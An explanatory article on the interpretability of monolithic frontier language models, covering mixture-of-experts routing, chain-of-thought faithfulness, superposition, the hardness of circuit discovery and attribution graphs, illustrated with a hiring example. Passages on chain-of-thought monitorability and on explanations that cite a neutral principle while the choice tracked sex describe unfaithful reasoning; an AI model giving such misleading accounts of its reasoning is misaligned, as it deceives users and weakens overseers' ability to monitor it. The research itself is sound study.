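# Why monolithic frontier AI models are hard to interpret, and what users can know about how they reason

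## What a monolithic model is, and what it would mean to know how it reasons

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers choose the layout of the model's neural network, and a training process then adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its output scores well. No programmer writes the rules the network uses to answer a question, and the numbers have no labels explaining what they do. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes to produce its output.

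Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers keep most of them closed, so customers send text to the company's computers and get text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained numbers, examine them and run the model themselves.

Suppose the owner of a small firm has two applicants for one bookkeeping job. Applicant A has eleven years of experience and a two-year gap in employment. Applicant B has five years of experience and a professional certificate. The owner pastes both CVs into a chat window and asks for a ranking. The model puts B first and adds a paragraph about the value of the certificate. The owner wants to know why the model chose B. The ranking may have depended on the certificate, the employment gap, the applicants' names, or the order in which the owner pasted the CVs, and the model could have written the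 same paragraph in each case.

### From weights to words

Training adjusts numbers called the model's weights, which then stay the same for every user and question. When the owner submits the CVs, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that a date in one line can affect how the model treats a job title in another. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. The intermediate numbers the network computes for this particular input are its activations.

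The network uses the last layer's output vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the higher-scoring tokens. Each pass through the layers therefore produces one token. The software appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete.

Some models pass the vectors through the same layers several times before producing the next token, a design called recurrent depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model, runs its 22 layers twice for each token, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture. According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a related design. Raschka thinks the reports are probably right, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

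A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its answer. In Raschka's illustration, a user asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model first tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, goes back, tries 3 and 7, and checks both conditions. The model generates the trace one token at a time, through the same passes that produce any other text, and each token becomes part of the input for later passes. The trace works as a scratch pad, and a longer trace gives the network more computation before it answers.

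Developers train this behaviour by rewarding the model on problems whose answers a program can check. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets no direct reward for steps that accurately describe its own computation. A trace about the two bookkeepers might contain a page comparing their experience and qualifications before it names B. The network produces each word on that page by a pass through its layers, and the trace doesn't record the computation within that pass. The owner may never see the page, because many products instead show a reasoning summary, a shortened or rewritten version of the trace.

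### One network, or several parts

A monolithic model is one network, trained as a whole, that uses a single set of weights for all tasks. It ranks applicants for a bookkeeping job with the same weights it uses to translate Portuguese and repair computer code, so it has no separate hiring component that an engineer could take out and test.

A multi-model system divides the work among models, tools and checkers that are separately built or testable, and software can record the messages they exchange. For the bookkeeping job, one tool might extract dates and qualifications from each CV. A model might then score the extracted lists against the owner's written criteria without seeing the names, and a checker might recompute the totals. The owner could then look up how many points the certificate earned. This record is the main attraction of proposals to build AI this way. However, if the scoring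 model is itself a large network, the log records the score but not how the network arrived at it.

A chat assistant that calls a search engine or a calculator falls between the two. Software can record the exchange with the tool, but one network still determines what to ask and what to do with the result.

### Why a mixture of experts is still one network

Many of the largest models use a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") network, every token goes through the same feed-forward step in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. "Expert" here means one of these networks, not a specialist in a particular field. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives a typical range of 8 to 128 experts per layer. Because only a few experts process each token,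 a model can use as little as 2–15% of its weights at a time.

The router multiplies the incoming vector x by its own weights to get one score per expert, converts the scores into probabilities, and keeps the highest few. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the probability the router assigned to that expert. The router selects experts for every token in every layer. Processing two CVs totalling 500 tokens in a network with 24 such layers therefore takes 12,000 routing choices. Training sets the router's weights along with all the others. Developers usually add a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, so that no expert goes unused, but they do not specify what any expert should handle.

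Researchers disagree about what the experts do. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes an early open-weight model of this type, reports that the model's developers looked for experts in mathematics, biology or philosophy and were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. Lasy and colleagues offer an explanation. They split the activations of two models into features, patterns that each correspond to something a person can name. For each expert in one late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning among about 50 groups. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features would fall in one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. The average was 11.3 groups in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so the experts were more coherent than chance would predict but far from limited to a single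 field.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Unrelated subjects seldom appear in the same passage, so one expert can handle both with little interference. This is related to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The penalty for using experts unevenly may also contribute. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject across many experts to use them evenly.

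Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give a more hopeful account in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They tested whether single neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward network, could signal 58 concepts across 12 models. Neurons in experts did this better than neurons in dense networks, and the advantage grew as the router selected a smaller share of the experts. They describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and call these models inherently interpretable at the level of the expert. However, they searched every layer and expert for the best case of each concept, so their test measures how clearly the best parts of a model signal each concept.

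Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile part of the dispute by counting neurons. They identified the 6.25% of neurons that contribute most on a given type of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same type shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different types. The neurons for each subject were spread across experts that also served other subjects, but the router favoured the experts that held a larger share of them.

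On all of these accounts, nobody specifies an expert's function before training, and researchers discover it afterward by observing the expert. An expert also has no use outside the network it was trained in. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore monolithic.

### What would count as knowing why

The owner who asks why the model ranked applicant B first might be satisfied by an explanation that is easy to follow, reasons that sound right, the actual causes of the ranking, or a good guess at how the model will rank the next applicants.

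Legibility is how easily a person can read and follow a text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) includes a rubric that gives a trace a good score if an unaided reader can follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or mistaken. Some traces fail even this test. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) cite an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents. OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original traces in that report, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

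A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the process behind the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match what the model computed. This may be the worst outcome for the judge. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. The owner finds the paragraph about the certificate persuasive because certificates matter in bookkeeping, but that is very little evidence of how the network works.

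Faithfulness is how far a stated explanation matches what caused the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break it into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference. If someone changed the line about B's certificate to its opposite and B still came first, the line was idle.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning. This fails if the name at the top of the CV had already produced the ranking and the trace only built a case for it.
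- Completeness: the explanation discloses every critical cause, including the employment gap if the gap counted.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness is an awkward fit among the four conditions that Barez and colleagues call jointly necessary, because they also grant that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly. If the model miscounted A's gap as five years, an owner who learns of the miscount has learned the real reason, even though the reasoning was poor. Faithfulness, in the sense of a match with causes, therefore does not require soundness. It requires text only for the causes that mattered, not for every multiplication. Jacovi and Goldberg urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

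Prediction is easier to test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave a second model a question, the first model's answer, and a slightly altered question, and had it predict the first model's new answer. It did so once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

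(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has closed a third of the gap to 100%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, explanations closed 11–37% of the gap. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of taking no active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

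That case resembles a hiring decision that depends on sex while the explanation cites a neutral rule, but it was not typical. When the models had to predict people's incomes, changing a person's education raised the rate of misleading explanations by about 40%, while changing sex, race or age did not raise it. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations failed mostly because the models had difficulty putting the most relevant considerations into words, and much less because of an attempt to obscure bias.

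An explanation can predict a model's answers without being faithful to its reasoning, although Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a trace may let an observer reproduce the answer and still omit a hint in the prompt that influenced that answer. Suppose the owner concludes that the model ranks applicants with certificates higher, and most of those applicants also have unbroken careers. The rule will predict most rankings even if the model responds only to career gaps. A faithful explanation can also fail to predict other answers. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model correctly reports that it judged a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The report does not help anyone predict whether the model will judge a pea as heavy as a dollar bill, because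 that depends on the weight it assigns to the bill.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. The first is secrecy, where a company or state withholds the details to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people affected by an algorithm cannot read code. The third is the scale and form of the computation, because methods that optimise over thousands of variables at once do not proceed in steps that match human reasoning.

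Disclosure would overcome secrecy, and training or a hired expert would make up for the owner's lack of technical literacy. Neither would remove the difficulty caused by the model's scale and form. An engineer with full access could print every activation behind the ranking of A and B but would still have to find the certificate, the gap or the name in the printout.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Humphreys (2009) defined this last difficulty more exactly for scientific simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether and why to accept the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. The definition is relative to a person and a time, so a model can be opaque to the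 owner and less so to its developer, or opaque now and less so in ten years. Opacity also depends on which elements are relevant. No one could follow every multiplication behind the ranking, but the owner's question may need only a few facts about the computation. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's point that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, in which the scientist would still have to recognise temperature or turbulence.

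### Who can see what

The table shows the usual situation. The user, developer and laboratory columns refer to a closed frontier model, while the researcher column refers to an open-weight model, which is a different and usually less capable network.

| | Ordinary user | Developer using an interface | Outside researcher with open weights | The laboratory itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
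| Summary of the trace | Often | Often | Seldom needed, as the trace is available | Yes |
| Full trace | Usually not | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | Only for a few fully open models | Yes |

Developers who pay for API access to a model may still not see its raw reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models, says that the company shows users only summaries of the reasoning tokens, for safety. Services that host OpenAI's open-weight models can return the raw trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how. It adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

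Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training record. Lasy and colleagues report how much text OLMoE processed at each training step, a figure its makers published, but list the figure for gpt-oss as "unreported". Even a complete record would be hard to use because of its size. Raschka mentions a modest-sized research model, with 3.5 billion weights, that was trained on 800 billion tokens.

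A few outsiders get more access than the table lists. Davies and Bearman report that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, received raw traces from participating developers under agreed terms during a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said that it may grant such access where a specific safety question warrants it. Anthropic has said that it would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture with evaluators if those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it also warns of leaks. Developers have a commercial reason for caution, since rivals can train their own models on raw traces. Traces also sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. These arrangements are for risk assessment, and they give the owner of the bookkeeping firm no way to request the trace behind a particular ranking.

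## Theory: why a large trained network has no readable parts

Theorists have offered several reasons why even full access to a network's weights and activations does not reveal how it ranked the two bookkeepers. Some are much better established than others.

### What training rewards

Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error called the loss, which usually measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. The usual loss contains no term for whether a person could follow the computation, so two networks with the same outputs get the same loss even if one is harder to understand.

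Such pairs are easy to construct. Suppose one number in a vector records whether an applicant holds a certificate (c) and another records an employment gap (g). Rotating these two numbers by 45° turns them into (c − g)/√2 and (c + g)/√2. If we rotate them back just before the next step uses them, every output stays the same, but each stored number now mixes the certificate with the gap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to the vectors that represent words. If we multiply them by any invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that follow, the model computes the same outputs, but its parts look different.

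This freedom exists where the network only adds and multiplies, as in the vectors it passes from layer to layer. Inside a feed-forward step, a function such as the ReLU acts on each number separately, turning negative numbers into zero and leaving the rest unchanged. A rotation there would change the output, so features have some tendency to line up with single numbers, or neurons. Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons do match a recognisable feature, though this seems rare in large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Even there, random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there. Readable parts can appear as a by-product of training, but the loss does not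 specifically favour them.

### How superposition works

Mixing becomes unavoidable when a network has more features than dimensions. In the standard picture, each feature has a direction in the space of activations. The network records a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation vector, and a later step reads it by taking the dot product of the vector with that direction. If two directions are at right angles, reading one picks up nothing from the other. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions that are all at right angles to each other, so any further feature must overlap with at least one other. Storing features in overlapping directions is called superposition, and the unwanted signal it causes is called interference.

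Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such overlap. Their small network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, when all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

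Overlap causes little error when features are rare. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two independent features, each present with probability p, and a single number to store them in. Dropping one feature gives an average squared error of p. Alternatively, the number can store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. A decoder then recovers whichever feature is present and fails only when both are, because +1 and −1 cancel. This happens with probability p², and both readings are then wrong, so the average error is 2p². If each feature appears in one text in a hundred, sharing the number gives an error of 0.0002, while dropping one feature gives 0.01, fifty times as much.

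Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, with their directions 120° apart. If the features are a certificate, an employment gap and a second language, their directions can be (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two of these directions is cos 120° = −½. The table gives the three readings in that order.

| Features present | Stored vector | Raw readings | Readings after the ReLU |
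|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Certificate and gap | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a lone feature perfectly, because its interference with the others is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the stored vector is the same as for an applicant with none of them. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell those two applicants apart. Elhage and colleagues found this triangle in their trained networks, where each feature takes up two-thirds of a dimension.

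Large models use vectors with thousands of dimensions, and these have far more room for directions that are nearly at right angles. To see how much, choose each direction by tossing a coin for every coordinate, so that it is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The cosine between two such directions is the average of d independent random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability that this cosine reaches ε in size to 2·exp(−dε²/2). N directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Adding up the probabilities for all the pairs gives less than N²·exp(−dε²/2), which equals 1 when

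N = exp(dε²/4)

With that many directions there is still some chance that no pair overlaps by ε or more, so a set of this size must exist. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 25, so the set contains e²⁵, or about 70 billion, directions.

A network could not make use of all of them, because small overlaps add up. If ten features are present and each overlaps an eleventh by just under 0.1, together they can produce a reading close to 1 for the eleventh, as if it were present too. According to the theory that Shi and colleagues survey, a single linear readout that works for every combination of k present features needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the vector can work with a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

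Computing new features also takes a larger network than storing the same number of existing ones. For certain families of logical tasks, Adler and Shavit proved that the number of features a network can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width, if its depth and numerical precision are fixed. Doubling the width from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise the number of available directions from e²⁵ to e⁵⁰, but it would raise this limit on computed features only about fourfold.

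It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure which findings from their small networks would generalise. The way models improve with size provides some indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues built a toy model in which the loss falls in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1, and measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open-weight language models. Shi and colleagues note that this match does not establish that interference is the cause. Some features also lie along curves or span several dimensions, so a single direction describes them badly.

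Shi and colleagues recount how researchers corrected one claim about computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple function separately to 100 features, and concluded from its low error that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task contained an unintended mixture of the features, and that the advantage vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later got a network to share its neurons among features by changing the loss to penalise large errors more heavily. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 features. With the ordinary squared error, the network handled only half of the features.

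A label for any one of those shared neurons would have to cover about a dozen things. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extend the problem from activations to weights. When features overlap, an apparent connection between two of them may be a side effect of the overlap, with no useful part in the computation. Olah and colleagues consider this a central issue in moving from attribution graphs, which explain a single output, to an account of the whole model.

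### The cost of finding a circuit

Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest circuit in a network, where a circuit is any set of neurons that can produce the ranking by itself. Even a network with only 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try, so the researcher needs a shortcut.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this problem have no fast general method, under standard assumptions. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which contain only feed-forward layers, and treated each neuron as a unit. One version asks whether a network contains a circuit, within a given size limit, that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input. This problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved it in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's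 size would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other hard problems. No such method exists if P ≠ NP, as is widely assumed.

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, or the method is allowed to fail on a small share of cases.

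These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that succeeds on every network, but they do not show that the networks people train are among the hard ones. Adolfi and colleagues allow that real networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The proofs concern perceptrons, but they are also relevant to neuron-by-neuron searches in language models, because most current language models are transformers, which contain perceptrons as their feed-forward steps.

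Researchers can meet weaker requests efficiently. They can find the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, or find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. To find such a circuit, a researcher deletes neurons one at a time until a deletion changes the answer, then restores the last one. The remaining circuit may still include many neurons it doesn't need. A popular automated method works in much the same way, removing components whose loss hardly affects the output. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this method often gives interesting results because it is well suited to the easier problem. They also suggest that circuits can seem correct on a researcher's test inputs but fail on others because matching the network on every input is harder.

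### Several explanations for one network

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding a circuit from the later step of working out what algorithm the circuit carries out. Either step can have more than one answer.

Consider a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. It might check for "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either. It might instead check for "A or B" and rule out "A and B". Both procedures give the same output for all four possible inputs, so a researcher has to look inside the network to tell which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could enumerate every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single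 circuit could be interpreted in several ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. The count was exhaustive and used the field's own criteria, but it covered only small examples and does not prove that every large network has the same problem.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general theorem about a test called causal abstraction. In this test, a researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces part of the network's internal state with the state it had on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can take any form, any network that meets some fairly weak conditions matches any algorithm perfectly. Roughly,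 different inputs must produce different activations, and the later layers must be able to produce every output. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently elaborate map can compute the algorithm's variables from them.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Luis met the auditor, and Luis gave the file to", where the right answer is Ana. The untrained models could not do this, yet the maps scored 100% on the test.

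Restricting the map to linear functions prevents these empty matches, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. More encouragingly, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on in the experiments, which suggests that the complexity of the map reflects something about what the network has learned.

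Researchers disagree about how much it matters that the same model behavior can have several explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed, in open-weight Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits it found differed in structure but performed the same function and were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. That would be a serious problem for a company that files a circuit with a regulator as evidence, since another competent analyst could file a different one. Both findings may be correct, because one study changed the inputs and the other changed the analysis.

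The model's confidence also seems to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of the neuron group that a demonstration would normally report, using pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence was low and less common when it was high. The choice between the two bookkeepers could easily be a low-confidence case, since both have a reasonable claim to the job.

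Earlier work also found that circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) responds with stability guarantees against changes in the set of examples. These guarantees make a circuit more reproducible, but another circuit could still explain the behaviour equally well.

### Is size to blame, or singleness?

None of these problems requires a frontier model. Superposition appears even when a network stores two features in one number, and Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations in networks small enough to enumerate. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of input facts that determines an output is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, though that layer can be very wide. But researchers can answer questions about a tiny network by exhaustive search, which becomes infeasible as networks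 grow.

A larger network also contains more to explain. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a typical ordering in which a network has far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features. Even with 10,000 features and at most three active at once, there are about 167 billion combinations. A researcher who had labelled all 10,000 features correctly could check only a tiny fraction of the ways they interact.

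Using one set of weights for every task adds to the overlap. Features from unrelated tasks, such as career gaps and Portuguese verb endings, are rarely active together, so they interfere least when they overlap. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. A network trained only to rank bookkeepers would have fewer features and less need to overlap them.

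In the same experiments, features that usually occurred together tended to end up at right angles to one another. In one network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten such features, the features within each group hardly overlapped. If large models behave similarly, a researcher who studies only how a model handles CVs may face a simpler problem than one who studies the whole network.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised an early version of the question about shared weights. Developers were then adapting one large model into many derivatives for particular tasks, while researchers had generally designed interpretability methods for task-specific models. Under the heading "one model-many models", the report asked how far the original model and its derivatives share the building blocks of their decisions. If they do share them, an explanation worked out for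 one task saves effort on the next, but otherwise each task needs its own investigation. The question still applies when a single set of weights handles every task. For example, a network may or may not use the same part to process a certificate in a job application as in a visa application.

Dividing a model into smaller ones does not fully solve the problem. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, groups of models that vote on each case. It counts a model as interpretable if a computer can efficiently produce explanations of its decisions, even if people would find them hard to read. A single linear model adds up weighted points, so the fewest changes that would reverse a decision are easy to find. A rejected applicant could list the possible improvements and start with the one worth the most points. If two such models must both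 accept the applicant, this method no longer works, because an improvement that gains points under one may lose them under the other.

Bassan and colleagues proved that the problem is intractable with just two linear models. It is also intractable for large groups of very small models, but tractable for a few decision trees, which produce an output through a series of simple tests. Ease of explanation therefore depends on the type of part and how the parts combine, as well as on their size. These proofs cover only voting, not multi-model systems that pass recorded messages from one part to the next.

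### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness proof concerns methods that must work on every network, including contrived ones that nobody would train. People regularly solve NP-complete problems when the cases they meet are easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the single-input version of the circuit problem into satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet existing solvers handle it reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues say that their results should not paralyse attempts to interpret networks.

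The owner of the bookkeeping firm is also asking for much less than a minimal circuit. To learn whether the names affected this ranking, the owner could swap them and run the model again, repeating the test if its answers vary. That answers the question for two CVs and one pair of names. The hardness results apply much more strongly to the question of whether names ever affect the ranking, for any applicants, because that question covers all possible inputs.

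The owner can also learn something useful from competing explanations, even without knowing which is right. For example, three different circuits might account for the ranking, and all three might use the applicants' names. But proving that every possible circuit uses the names would again be hard in the worst case.

A partial explanation could also be good enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that networks compute with real numbers, which have natural measures of distance. Researchers could use such a measure to give partial credit to an explanation that is nearly right, which a strict definition would count as a failure. An account that correctly predicted 95 of 100 rankings might be enough for the owner, and the theorems do not rule out such an account for any particular trained model.

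## Laboratory studies of what happens inside large models

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on a text and save all of its activations, with a vector for every token at every layer. With 500 tokens, 24 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers, the file for the two bookkeepers' CVs would contain 48 million numbers. Most of these numbers mix several features because of superposition, so researchers first look for better units than single neurons.

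### Splitting activations into features

The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on saved activations. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

a = ReLU(W₁x + b),  x̂ = W₂a

Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

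‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the features' strengths multiplied by λ, a constant that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every vector from a blend of all its features, and no feature would need to correspond to anything in particular.

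The penalty also guarantees that the autoencoder leaves something out. Suppose a feature has strength s and its direction overlaps with no other feature's. If the autoencoder records it at strength a, it adds (s − a)² + λa to the loss, which is smallest when a = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder records a feature of strength 1 at 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 as zero.

The directions that training produces have no names, so a researcher, or another language model, reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. The features are often narrower than the researcher would like, and the penalty helps explain why. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, an applicant with both a certificate and an employment gap had the vector (½, √3/2). An autoencoder can rebuild this vector from the two separate features with a penalty of 2λ, or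 from a single "certificate and gap" feature with a penalty of λ.

### From features to a graph of one answer

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point but not how the network gets from one state to the next. To describe that change, researchers use a transcoder, which has a similar form and two-part loss. It takes the vector that enters a feed-forward step and predicts the vector that comes out, so it can replace the step.

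Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version at Anthropic called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Its loss is

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here y is the true output of a feed-forward step, ŷ is the prediction, Wᵢ contains feature i's output weights, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, and the total penalty is close to a fixed amount per active feature. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

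Ameisen and colleagues use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features contributed to one token of the output. They proceed as follows:

1. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one.
2. They run the version with transcoders, keeping those attention patterns fixed. At each layer they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, and the graph shows these corrections as "error nodes". The output now matches the original exactly, but only for this prompt.
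3. They calculate the arrows between features. An arrow's size is the strength of the first feature times the weight of its connection to the second. If a "certificate" feature has strength 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a feature that promotes the answer B, it contributes 0.6. All the contributions to a feature simply add up.
4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.
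5. They group related features by hand and give each group a label.
6. They suppress or boost a group in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the transcoder could reach the same output by a different route from the model's. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the procedure to a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer.

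### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is an unusually good test case because researchers can try all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly which ones activate a given feature. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains parallel routes to the answer.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds another for sums near 92. A separate route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a "lookup" feature that is active when the model adds one of each. The lookup feature then promotes sums ending in 5. Another route has intermediate precision. The routes meet near the end of the network, where the rough size and last digit are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is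 the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

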